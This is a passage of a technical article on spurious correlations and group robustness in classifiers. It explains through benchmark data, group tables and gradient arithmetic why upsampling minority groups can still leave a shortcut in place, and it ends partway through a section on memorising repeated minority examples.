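# Why upsampling minority groups can hurt generalisation

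## Shortcuts, groups and the ways of balancing data

Upsampling is a technique for training a machine-learning model on uneven data. Models train on batches, small sets of examples that are each used to compute one update. Ordinarily every example has the same chance of entering a batch. Upsampling gives rare kinds of examples a higher chance, so the model trains on the same few examples repeatedly. Engineers mostly use it for classifiers, models that assign labels to inputs, when most of the data contains a misleading pattern. It takes little extra computation and often helps. However, Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler argued in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) that a model trained on evenly mixed batches still prioritises the easy, misleading feature. Whether upsampling "hurts" generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data, depends on the comparison, because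 a method can beat ordinary training and still do worse than another way of balancing the same data.

### Waterbirds and its four groups

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced Waterbirds, the image dataset that is the standard illustration of the problem. They cut birds out of photographs from an existing catalogue of bird species and pasted each one onto a new background. The task is to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans, mallards and grebes) from landbirds (all the rest). The backgrounds show either water (ocean and lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land.

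The background is a *spurious attribute*, one that is correlated with the label in the training data but does not define it. The shape of the bird's bill and body is a *core feature*, which defines the label and stays predictive even for a duck photographed in a forest. A classifier that outputs "waterbird" whenever the picture contains water follows a *shortcut*, a prediction rule that relies on a spurious attribute.

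A *group* consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and their sizes in the training set are very unequal:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Within each class, the common group that fits the correlation is the *majority group* and the rare one that breaks it is the *minority group*. The 1,057 waterbirds on water are a majority group, even though landbirds on land outnumber them by more than three to one. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses the terms "bias-aligned" for majority images and "bias-conflicting" for minority images, and both are common in the literature.

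### Why ordinary training ends in the shortcut

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. If group $g$ has $n_g$ examples and average loss $L_g$, the same quantity is $\sum_g (n_g/n)\,L_g$, so each group counts in proportion to its size. In Waterbirds, landbirds on land carry 73% of the weight and waterbirds on land carry 1.2%.

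A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) correctly, so a model could gain from using the bird as well only on the other 240. That gain is small, but a model that recognised birds perfectly would still have a lower average loss than one that used the shortcut, so group sizes alone don't explain the failure. It also happens because the background is easier to learn, as Asaad and colleagues stress, and because a large network can instead memorise the 240 exceptions, fitting each one through details peculiar to that image that don't help on new images.

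Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, show both effects in a small artificial problem. Each input has one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate and 1,200 coordinates of pure noise. The core attribute always agrees with the label, and the spurious attribute has a correlation of 0.8 with the label. They multiplied the spurious coordinate by four because a simple linear classifier learns faster from a coordinate on a larger scale. The core coordinate alone would separate the two classes with an error rate of about one in a hundred billion, but the ERM classifier still used the spurious coordinate to separate the majority examples and memorised the minority examples using their noise coordinates.

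Real networks behave similarly. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly, including the minority images. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% in its worst group. The network had fit the minority images in training but did not generalise well from them.

### Measuring a failure that the average hides

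Average accuracy can stay high while one group fails, and a small invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose a classifier faces 1,000 new images, mixed roughly as in the Waterbirds training set:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Waterbird on water | 250 | 240 | 96% |
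| All images | 1,000 | 965 | 96.5% |

If the classifier got every waterbird on land wrong, the average would fall only from 96.5% to 96.1%. Separate scores for the two classes, 97.4% for landbirds and 93.8% for waterbirds, are hardly more informative.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy over all groups, here 40%. *Group-balanced accuracy* is the mean of the group accuracies with equal weight on each, here (99 + 70 + 40 + 96)/4, or about 76%. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of training methods, calls this "adjusted accuracy". The two measures can rank methods differently, since a method may raise accuracy a good deal in three groups but leave it unchanged in the worst group.

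Sagawa and colleagues gave the Waterbirds test set equal numbers of land and water backgrounds within each class, so that it had enough minority images for a stable estimate. They compute average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. A plain average over the test images would be different and usually lower. The gap between groups persists in later work. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports 97.3% accuracy on landbirds on land and 56.5% on waterbirds on land.

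### Upsampling, subsampling and loss weighting

If the trouble comes from unequal weights $n_g/n$, the obvious remedy is to make the weights equal. With $G$ groups, each should count for $1/G$. There are three common ways of getting there, and they differ in what they do to a single example from group $g$:

| Method | Chance of being the next example drawn | Factor on its loss |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | $1/n$ | 1 |
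| Upsampling | $1/(G n_g)$ | 1 |
| Subsampling | $1/(G n_{min})$ if kept, 0 if discarded | 1 |
| Loss weighting | $1/n$ | $n/(G n_g)$ |

Upsampling amounts to picking a group at random and then picking an example from that group. This produces a *group-balanced batch*, in which every group has the same expected share. With 4,795 draws per pass through Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land is drawn about 21 times per pass, while each landbird on land is drawn about once every three passes.

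Subsampling cuts every group down to the size of the smallest, $n_{min}$, before training. For Waterbirds, this leaves 56 images per group, 224 in all, and discards 95% of the data. The remaining images all appear equally often in training, but the model never trains on most of the landbird images.

Loss weighting leaves the sampling unchanged and multiplies each example's loss by a factor, about 21 for a waterbird on land and about 0.34 for a landbird on land. Only the ratio between the factors matters for the balance, so some papers use a different scale, such as $n/n_g$. An example's chance of being drawn times its loss factor is $1/(G n_g)$, the same as for upsampling. Both methods therefore have the same expected loss, $(1/G)\sum_g L_g$, as *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) also notes. But a batch of 32 images holds about eight waterbirds on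 land under upsampling and usually none under loss weighting.

All three methods can balance classes as well as groups. *Class balancing* equalises the labels and ignores the spurious attribute; in the formulas, the number of classes replaces $G$ and the class size replaces $n_g$. Waterbirds has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, and upsampling by class brings each to half of the batch. Within each class, however, 95% of the birds still appear on their usual background. Waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% to 2.5% of the batch, and a rule that predicts the class from the background is still 95% accurate. After group balancing, the same rule is right half the time. Asaad and colleagues make their claim about group balancing, which removes the correlation from the batch.

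### One word for two methods

The names vary between papers. Idrissi and colleagues use "reweighting" to mean changing the sampling probabilities, which is upsampling in the terms above. Their abbreviations RWY and RWG stand for upsampling by class and by group, and SUBY and SUBG for subsampling by class and by group. Sagawa and colleagues introduce "upweighting" with a formula for weights on the loss, but in their experiments they draw from each group with equal probability, so their results are also about upsampling.

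LaBonte and colleagues point out the confusion and call the three methods "subsetting", "upsampling" and "upweighting". Asaad and colleagues call upsampling by group "Resampling". A column headed "reweighting" may contain results for either upsampling or upweighting, so anyone comparing published scores has to check what the code did to the batches.

### The data sets

Most of the evidence about balancing comes from seven data sets. The figures below describe their training sets, using the most extreme versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10.

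| Data set | Label | Spurious attribute | Examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 55,000 | 249 digits in an unusual colour |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | type of object | type of image damage | 45,060 | 228 images with unusual damage |
| bFFHQ | young or old | gender | 19,200 | 96 young men and old women |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
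| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments without a mention |
| MultiNLI | relation between two sentences | negation word | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation |

Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits. *Learning from Failure* (2020) introduced a construction in which each digit has its own colour, and minority images show the digit in one of the nine other colours. Lee and colleagues give counts for four versions, with nominal minority shares of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. The 5% version has 2,449 minority images. The 0.5% version has 249, spread over 90 minority pairs of digit and colour, which is fewer than three per pair on average. Since 90 of the 100 groups are minority groups, group-balanced accuracy mostly measures accuracy on minority images.

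Corrupted CIFAR-10 applies the same idea to small photographs of vehicles and animals, with frost, blur or noise in place of colour. *Learning from Failure* and Lee and colleagues used different sets of ten corruptions, so scores on the two versions are hard to compare.

The faces in bFFHQ come from the photo site Flickr. Most of the women are aged 10 to 29 and most of the men 40 to 59. Researchers usually report accuracy on the minority images alone because, as Lee and colleagues explain, half of a balanced test set would be young women and old men. A classifier can correctly label these people as young or old from gender alone, which would inflate the score.

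Waterbirds is small, and some of its images are mislabelled. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) lists three landbird species, including the Western Meadowlark, that are labelled "waterbird". Most published scores still use the uncorrected labels. The smallest group has only 56 images, so even a few wrong labels could matter once upsampling repeats them.

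In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, almost all the gender imbalance is in the blond class, which has 22,880 women and 1,387 men. The non-blond class is nearly even, with 71,629 women and 66,874 men. Balancing the classes alone therefore helps somewhat here, since it raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%.

CivilComments is a dataset of online comments. The table describes a coarse version with four groups, where the attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight identities, such as Muslim, female or Black. The correlation is weaker than in the image data, as 58% of the toxic comments mention an identity, against 38% of the others. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark collection, scores the same task over 16 groups, one for each pair of identity and label. Yang and colleagues use a version with 148,304 training comments. A model's worst-group score on one version is a poor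 guide to its score on another.

The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of words such as "never" and "nobody", since 76% of the pairs that contain one are contradictions. Only 7% of all pairs contain one, so this shortcut helps with far fewer examples than the background does in Waterbirds. Class balancing has no effect because the three classes are already equal in size.

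### Who knows the groups, and when

Balancing by group requires knowing the spurious attribute of every training example. Labelling it is expensive for 162,770 portraits, and impossible if nobody has noticed the shortcut. Yang and colleagues, and later Asaad and colleagues, therefore compare methods under three conditions: group labels in both the training and validation sets, in the validation set only, or in neither. The validation set is separate data that engineers use to choose settings such as the learning rate and when to stop training.

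Without group labels for the training data, engineers can balance the classes or guess the groups. Just Train Twice guesses the groups by training a first model briefly with ERM and treating its mistakes as probable minority examples. It then repeats those examples while training a second model. Other methods fit part of the model on the validation set. Last-layer retraining, which freezes a network's features and refits only its final linear layer, often does this. It then learns from group labels that competing methods use only to choose settings, so the comparison is not quite even.

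If no group labels exist anywhere, Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst *class*, which they found surprisingly effective. This can fail, as in the invented table above, where accuracy is 93.8% on the worst class but 40% on the worst group. Asaad and colleagues attribute their losses on CelebA to the same effect, since most blond people in its validation set are women. The problem is smaller on Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds within each class of the validation set. A method that uses "no group information" on Waterbirds therefore still benefits from the group knowledge used to build that set.

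Group labels may well be more valuable in the validation set than in the training set. Idrissi and colleagues also chose models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. Worst-group test accuracy, averaged over four data sets, then fell by 17.2 percentage points for upsampling by group and by 15.6 for ERM. Using group labels in training, to upsample by group rather than by class, had raised it by 2.2 points.

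## The claim that equal shares still teach the shortcut

The claim comes from a short passage in which Asaad and colleagues explain a table of results. Their method, GERNE, which computes each update from two batches with different mixes of groups, scored higher than upsampling by group on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and bFFHQ. They say this is because the upsampled model still tends to prioritise "the easy-to-learn spurious features associated with the majority group", such as the colours in Colored MNIST, and so ends up with a biased representation. A network's representation is the list of numbers it computes from an input before its final layer turns them into a label.

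Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. In a group-balanced batch, the majority and minority groups appear equally often.
2. The spurious attribute that goes with the majority group is easier to learn than the core feature.
3. Networks learn easy features in preference to hard ones.
4. Therefore a network trained on group-balanced batches learns a representation biased towards the spurious attribute, and it generalises worse.

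"Worse" here means worse than GERNE. In the same table, upsampling by group scores well above ERM on every data set, so the claim is no reason to return to ordinary batches. Asaad and colleagues offer the explanation after the fact, and no experiment in their main text tests it separately. Colored MNIST is also an odd example, since the two methods differ by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points there, compared with 13 points on bFFHQ.

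Another of their experiments bears on the claim indirectly. Using the version of Colored MNIST with the fewest minority images, they varied how far GERNE shifts the mix of groups away from that of the training data. Over three successive settings, the share of each digit's images with their usual colour fell from 99.5%, as in class-balanced training, to about 55% and then to 10%. The last setting gives each of the ten colours an equal share and has the same expected loss as upsampling by group. Accuracy on unbiased test images rose at each step, so the model learned more about the digits' shapes from equal shares than from a mix that still favoured the usual colours. The model could still learn some of the shortcut from equal shares, but anyone arguing this would need to explain why.

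### Why ease of learning is not enough

Ease of learning alone can't explain why a network would learn the shortcut from group-balanced batches, because in those batches the spurious attribute carries no information about the label. Networks learn by gradient descent, which computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight (the gradient) and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the average gradient on a feature's weight is zero, training has no consistent tendency to use that feature, however simple it is.

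The smallest possible model shows this. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and let the attribute $a$ be $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land. A logistic model with a single weight $w$ gives each image the score $wa$ and has the loss

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-y\,w\,a}\right), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dw} = \frac{-ya}{1 + e^{\,y\,w\,a}}.$$

Training starts at $w = 0$, where the denominator is 2 and the expected gradient is $-\mathbb{E}[ya]/2$. The product $ya$ is $+1$ when background and label agree and $-1$ when they don't. If 99.5% of the examples agree, $\mathbb{E}[ya] = 0.995 - 0.005 = 0.99$ and the gradient is $-0.495$, so the weight on the background grows quickly. In a group-balanced batch half of the examples agree, so $\mathbb{E}[ya] = 0$ and the gradient is zero.

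Making the attribute easier to learn doesn't change this. Idrissi and colleagues multiplied their spurious coordinate by four, which also multiplies its gradient by four. At 99.5% agreement the gradient becomes $-1.98$, while a core feature of ordinary size that always matches the label has a gradient of $-0.5$, so the shortcut's weight initially grows about four times as fast. With balanced data the attribute's gradient is still zero.

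Weights don't stay at zero, of course, so it's worth following the model further into training. Suppose it also has a weight $u$ on a core feature that equals the label. Write $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. With balanced data, the expected gradient on the attribute's weight is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(w-u) - \sigma(-w-u)\right].$$

This gradient is zero whenever $w = 0$, however much the model has learned about the core feature. When $w$ is positive, the gradient is also positive, so gradient descent reduces $w$. Training on balanced data therefore doesn't introduce the shortcut in this model, and it gradually removes one that is already there. The removal can be slow, however, because a model that already classifies confidently with the core feature makes few errors from which it could unlearn the background. At $w = 1$, the gradient is about thirty times smaller when $u = 5$ (0.008) than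 when $u = 0$ (0.23).

The conclusion also holds for deep networks, which can compute far more complicated functions of the background than $wa$. If both labels are equally likely on every background, no function of the background alone predicts the label better than a coin toss. In Colored MNIST with equal shares, a prediction of the digit based only on its colour is right one time in ten, which is chance. In a batch of 32 random draws, the share of examples whose label and background agree is typically within about nine percentage points of one half, but these deviations go in both directions and cancel over many batches.

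So the argument is missing a step that makes the attribute informative again. Upsampling repeats a small number of distinct minority examples, and the network may memorise them. If it does, their loss falls to almost nothing, and most of the remaining gradient comes from majority examples, in which the attribute predicts the label perfectly. The network may also have learned the shortcut before the batches were balanced, for instance in an earlier phase of ordinary training. Or the engineers may have balanced the wrong attribute, or balanced the right one but left part of the correlation in place.

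### Do networks learn easy features first?

The premise that networks prefer easy features has good support, but mostly from unbalanced data. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, tested it in a setting where they could control how easy the shortcut was to learn. Their inputs are strings of plus and minus ones. In one typical experiment, the label is the product of ten particular entries, and the spurious attribute is the product of four others. These products, called parities, get much harder to learn as the number of entries grows. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the probability that the attribute and label agree, so $\lambda = 0.5$ corresponds to group-balanced data. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, mostly on a stream of new examples so that it could not memorise repeated ones.

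With $\lambda = 0.9$, the network learned the four-entry shortcut early and the ten-entry core feature much later. Stronger correlations delayed learning of the core feature more, though the delay was small up to a threshold and then grew steeply. Even a spurious attribute almost as complex as the core feature caused a substantial delay. With unlimited data, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even at $\lambda = 0.99$. With limited data, slower learning of the core feature coincided with worse final performance.

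Their analysis of the first training step explains the order. Apart from sign, the extra gradients on the two kinds of entries, compared with irrelevant entries, are

$$\text{spurious: } \left(\lambda - \tfrac12\right)(\xi_{s-1} - \xi_{s+1}), \qquad \text{core: } \tfrac12\,(\xi_{c-1} - \xi_{c+1}).$$

Here $s$ and $c$ are the numbers of entries in the two products, and the size of $\xi_k$ shrinks roughly as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$ for inputs with $n$ entries. For $s = 4$ and $c = 10$, this makes the gradient for the easy, spurious feature larger than the other feature's by a factor that grows like $n^3$. But the spurious gradient is also multiplied by $\lambda - \frac12$, which equals $\mathbb{E}[ya]/2$ from the logistic model above and is zero when the groups are balanced.

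The later slowdown in learning the core feature follows the same pattern. Qiu and colleagues assume that one part of the network already uses the shortcut as well as possible, while the rest still outputs roughly zero. The gradient towards the core feature is then $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times what it would be without a spurious correlation, or 36% of that size at $\lambda = 0.9$ and 2% at $\lambda = 0.995$. When the data are balanced, at $\lambda = 0.5$, there is no slowdown, and Qiu and colleagues use this case as their baseline for a task without a spurious correlation.

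They also found that networks don't always learn the easy feature first. When they replaced parities with staircase functions, which a network can learn one step at a time, the network learned the spurious and core features side by side. This matters for methods that guess the minority group from an early model's mistakes. In the staircase experiments, the overlap between guessed and true minority examples stayed below one half, on a scale where one is a perfect match.

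Their results on forgetting are more favourable to the claim. At high values of $\lambda$, the spurious feature stayed in the network long after it had learned the core feature. At around $\lambda = 0.6$ it faded. A simplified calculation suggests why. Let $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_s$ be the strengths with which the network uses the core and spurious features. The expected loss is then

$$-\lambda \log \sigma(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1-\lambda)\log \sigma(\gamma_c - \gamma_s).$$

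As long as $\gamma_c$ is finite, the best value of $\gamma_s$ is positive for any $\lambda$ above one half, so a network that never becomes perfectly confident in the core feature keeps gaining a little from the shortcut. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the best value is zero. Switching to balanced batches halfway through training therefore removes the gain from using the shortcut, but the network's weights still contain it at that point. Runs at a fixed $\lambda$ can't show how quickly balanced batches would erase it.

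In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) solved exactly the whole course of training for a simpler model, a linear classifier with squared loss that sees a new example at each step, in the limit of very many input dimensions. The inputs form two Gaussian clouds centred on opposite points. In their study of spurious correlations, the clouds are equally common and equally spread out, and one linear rule determines the labels in both. The spurious attribute is the cloud an example belongs to, which is enough to classify 90% of the examples correctly.

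The classifier learns the shortcut, which is the direction between the clouds, on a timescale of $1/(\eta(v+\Delta))$ and the true rule on a timescale of $1/(\eta\Delta)$. Here $\eta$ sets the learning rate, $v$ is the squared distance of each cloud's centre from the midpoint, and $\Delta$ is the variance within a cloud. In the example, $v = 16$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, so the shortcut's timescale is 161 times shorter. The classifier first aligned almost perfectly with the shortcut, then turned away and ended up almost perfectly aligned with the true rule.

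It would be easy to mistake this for evidence about balanced batches, since the two clouds are equally common. But the labels within each cloud are very uneven. Splitting the data by cloud and label gives groups of roughly 45%, 5%, 5% and 45%. It is like a bird data set with as many water backgrounds as land backgrounds, in which nearly all the waterbirds are still on water. In the solution of Jain and colleagues, the classifier's final alignment with the shortcut is

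$$M_\infty = \frac{M^*\beta + v\,\alpha}{v + \Delta},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how uneven the labels are within a cloud, $M^*$ is the overlap between the true rule and the direction between the clouds, and $\beta$ is a constant that depends on $M^*$ and $\Delta$. When the labels are even, $\alpha$ and $M^*$ are both zero, and so is $M_\infty$. A classifier that starts with no alignment then never acquires any, however far apart the clouds are. Jain and colleagues get even labels by choosing the true rule and not by resampling the data, so this isn't a direct test of upsampling, but it agrees with the zero gradient in the logistic model.

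One of their results supports a weaker version of the claim. In a second setting, they gave the two groups the same centre, evenly split labels and slightly different true labelling rules. This setting has no shortcut, yet the classifier first learned the group with the larger variance, almost regardless of how common each group was. They saw something similar with photographs from CIFAR-10, where a group of darker images needed a larger share of the training data to reach the same error as a group of brighter ones. Equal shares therefore don't guarantee equal accuracy. But in these experiments the difference arises because one group gives a stronger signal, and the classifier has no spurious attribute to exploit.

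Group sizes alone also affect the order in which a network learns, which matters if the network picks up its bias before the balancing starts. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split the training loss into majority and minority parts. They proved that when the minority part is small enough, every solution to the full problem lies very close to a solution that ignores the minority. Gradient descent tends to approach the majority-only solution first and can then take a long time to correct it, because the gradients nearby are tiny.

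Bachoc and colleagues measured the delay in learning a rare class by removing different fractions of one class's images from CIFAR-10 and training several standard image networks. When 1% of the class's images remained, ResNet-18 took nearly four times as long to reach 90% training accuracy on that class as to reach 90% overall. With 30% remaining it took about twice as long, and with 80% there was no delay. The experiments had a rare class but no spurious attribute, and the researchers deliberately left out resampling. The results make it plausible that a network trained first with ERM will enter the balanced phase with a solution that mostly ignores the minority, but they are not a reason to expect such a solution from a network that gets balanced batches from the beginning.

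### When balancing leaves a correlation in place

The zero-gradient objection has a premise of its own, namely that balancing really removes the correlation. It does for the attribute that the engineers labelled. Whether the rest of the image is then harmless depends on how the data came about. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out conditions for this. They study joint balancing, which gives each example with label $y$ and attribute $a$ the weight

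$$\frac{P(y)\,P(a)}{P(y,a)}.$$

The weights make label and attribute independent but keep the overall frequency of each. In Waterbirds, waterbirds would remain 23% of the data, and a waterbird on land would get a weight of about 15, compared with 21 under full group balancing.

Schrouff and colleagues proved that the best model for jointly balanced data relies only on the core feature if the original data meet two conditions. Once the attribute is known, the non-core parts of the input must add no information about the label or the core feature, and once the label is known, the core feature must add no information about the attribute. A data set made by pasting birds onto backgrounds should come close to meeting both conditions, whereas photographs of birds in their real habitats might not. Balancing can also work when the conditions are not met.

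They then built tasks that meet or violate the conditions. In most of them, the network must decide whether a handwritten digit is small or large, and the spurious attribute is a strip of coloured noise at the top of the image. In the other task, the network must predict whether readers found a product review helpful, and the spurious attribute is altered spellings of common words. The table shows accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation.

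| Task | Training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, noise colour as the only shortcut | unbalanced | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, noise colour as the only shortcut | jointly balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Digits with a second spurious attribute | balanced for the first attribute only | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits, noise colour also depends on the label | jointly balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% |
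| Helpfulness of reviews | class-balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Helpfulness of reviews | jointly balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% |

The successful case on the digits comes close to a direct test of the claim, because Schrouff and colleagues also trained a second classifier to read the noise colour from the network's representation. This classifier was right 99.6% of the time after unbalanced training but only 48.6% after balanced training, which is no better than guessing. The colour was surely easier to learn than the shape of a digit, yet the network trained on balanced data had apparently not learned it. However, Schrouff and colleagues mostly balanced their data by subsampling, so their networks didn't train on many copies of a few minority images. The result counts against the idea that equal shares are enough to teach a shortcut, but leaves open whether repetition could.

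The failures show how a correlation can remain after balancing. In one, the label was correlated with a green cross in the top left or top right corner as well as with the noise colour. Balancing the noise colour left the cross as a usable shortcut, and the worst group reached only 55.5%.

In the task with a worst-group accuracy of zero, the colour of the noise is an easy feature that still predicts the label after balancing. The colour followed the rule "label or attribute", so it took one value only when both were 0 and the other value in the remaining three cases. If balancing makes all four combinations of label and attribute equally common, the attribute doesn't predict the label, but the network receives the colour as input, not the attribute. The first colour always means label 0, and the second means label 1 in two cases out of three, so a rule based on colour alone is right for three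 of the four combinations.

In the review task, the worst group did considerably better with joint balancing than with class balancing. But when each model was tested on data like its own training data, the jointly balanced model was 57.4% accurate and the class-balanced model 65.8%. Schrouff and colleagues attribute this to the direction of cause and effect. The words of a review influence its rating, whereas a digit's label determines its shape. In tasks like the review task, balancing can create a dependence between the core feature and the attribute that the original data did not have.

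Schrouff and colleagues also trained a VGG network on 4,096 portraits from CelebA. Balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, and starting from a network already trained on a large image collection raised it to 72.6%, still clearly below the average accuracy of 87.4%. Without this pretraining, the second classifier could still predict perceived gender from the representation 70.9% of the time after balancing, down from 86.8% on unbalanced data. This looks more like the biased representation that Asaad and colleagues describe. But after further tests, Schrouff and colleagues suspect that another attribute correlated with hair colour is responsible. In that case, the problem would be that a relevant attribute was left unbalanced, not that the network relies on one that balancing has made uninformative.

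### Choosing the wrong groups

Engineers can also balance groups that have little to do with the shortcut. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) bases its set-up on a real case in medical imaging. A model that diagnosed disease from chest X-rays was more accurate for one sex than for the other, and resampling the data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as a shortcut, and these were present in different proportions of men and women.

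Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four data sets: digits, chest X-rays, celebrity portraits and online comments. Each has a label, a spurious attribute and a second attribute that stands in for sex. All three are evenly split. The spurious attribute agrees with the label in 95% of examples with one value of the second attribute and 80% of those with the other. A model that uses the shortcut will therefore look unfair with respect to the second attribute, although that attribute alone does not predict the label.

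They trained models with upsampling by group and three other methods that use group labels, and changed only how the groups were defined. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. On test data without the correlation, some definitions raised AUC by more than 0.07 compared with ERM, and others lowered it by up to 0.08. Groups based on the second attribute alone did worse than ERM in 10 of 16 experiments. These figures cover other methods as well as upsampling, so they don't show how often upsampling did harm.

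For upsampling, simple arithmetic explains most of the pattern. Alloula and colleagues calculated how far the training mix is from an even mix of all eight combinations after balancing by each grouping. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical. The divergence is 0.527 for the original data, and it stays there after balancing by the label, the spurious attribute or the second attribute alone, or by the label and the second attribute together. Within each of these groupings, the groups are already the same size, so upsampling has nothing to correct.

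Balancing by the label and the spurious attribute reduces the divergence to 0.113. Some divergence remains because the minority examples come unevenly from the two halves of the data. They make up 5% of one half and 20% of the other, so even when they fill half of every batch, 80% of them share one value of the second attribute. Balancing all eight combinations brings the divergence to zero. Across the four data sets, groupings with a lower divergence generally performed better, with absolute correlations between 0.73 and 0.97.

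The divergence explains why a poorly chosen grouping fails to help, but not why it would do worse than ERM. If upsampling doesn't change the expected mix, any drop in performance must come from something else, such as how the program draws examples or chance differences between the three training runs behind each result. Alloula and colleagues suggest that the methods themselves may be slightly worse than ERM on the same mix of data. They advise against balancing when nobody knows whether the labelled attributes are related to the model's errors.

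Balancing two groups was also not always the best way to close the gap between them. Averaged over upsampling and group DRO, which puts more weight on whichever group has the highest loss, balancing by the second attribute left the worse-off of its two groups at 69.4% accuracy, slightly below the 70.5% from standard training (ERM). Balancing by the label and the spurious attribute raised the worse-off group's accuracy to 77.9%.

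Errors in the group labels did much less damage than choosing the wrong attribute. Alloula and colleagues grouped examples by label and spurious attribute, and deliberately gave between 1% and 50% of them the wrong group label. For upsampling, the divergence rose only from 0.113 to 0.116 with 10% of the group labels wrong, and to 0.189 with half of them wrong. Performance declined once more than 10% were wrong, but both upsampling and group DRO still did better than ERM.

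## Why copies are not new examples

Upsampling changes how often a model trains on each image, but it adds no new images. One version of Colored MNIST has only 249 minority images among 55,000, but 90 of its 100 groups are minority groups. Giving each group an equal share of the draws therefore gives minority images 90% of them. In one pass of 55,000 draws, the model trains on each minority image about 199 times. The 54,751 majority images share the remaining 5,500 draws, about 0.1 each, so the model trains on a minority image roughly 2,000 times as often as a majority image.

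The network can easily memorise a minority image through a detail such as a stray pixel, because that detail appears about 200 times per pass, always with the same label. It has far less opportunity to memorise any particular majority image. This difference can bring a shortcut back even though the batches are balanced.

### The gradient after memorisation

The attribute has a zero gradient in balanced batches only as long as the model fits the majority and minority examples equally well. Take the logistic model from the previous section. Let $r$ be one minus the probability that the model gives to the right label, averaged over a set of examples. In a group-balanced batch, the expected gradient on the attribute's weight $w$ is then

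$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{maj} - r_{min}).$$

Suppose the model gives the right label a probability of 80% on majority examples and 99% on minority examples, because it has memorised them. Then $r_{maj} = 0.2$, $r_{min} = 0.01$ and the gradient is $-0.095$. Gradient descent therefore raises $w$, which pushes the model back towards the shortcut. Minority examples still fill half of every batch, but each one now has a twentieth of the effect on the gradient that a majority example has.

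At this point, how easy the attribute is to learn does matter. The gradient on the weight of a core feature that equals the label is $-\frac12(r_{maj} + r_{min})$, or $-0.105$, so core and spurious features of the same size would gain weight at about the same speed. If the spurious feature were four times as large, as in Idrissi and colleagues' artificial problem, its gradient would be $-0.38$. Memorisation can therefore supply the step missing from Asaad and colleagues' argument.

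We can also work out how far the shortcut's weight $w$ would grow. Suppose the core feature adds $u$ to the score of every example, and memorised details add $m$ to the scores of the minority training examples only. Majority examples then score $u + w$ and minority examples $u - w + m$. The gradient on $w$ vanishes when these are equal, at $w = m/2$. The probabilities of 80% and 99% correspond to $u = 1.39$ and $m = 3.21$ when $w = 0$. If $u$ and $m$ stayed fixed, $w$ would rise to 1.60, and the model would give every training example a probability of about 95% on the right label. But a new minority image doesn't contain the memorised details, so it would score about $-0.2$ and be misclassified. In a real training run $u$ keeps growing as well, so whether the model classifies new minority images correctly depends on whether $u$ grows fast enough to stay above $w$.

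The training curves of Asaad and colleagues fit this account. With equal shares on Colored MNIST, their model correctly classified almost all the minority training images but a smaller share of the majority ones. They note that overfitting is likely when a minority group has very few images. Equal shares still worked better than the less balanced mixes, so memorisation may have reduced the benefit of balancing but didn't cancel it.

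### Why the margin depends on distinct examples

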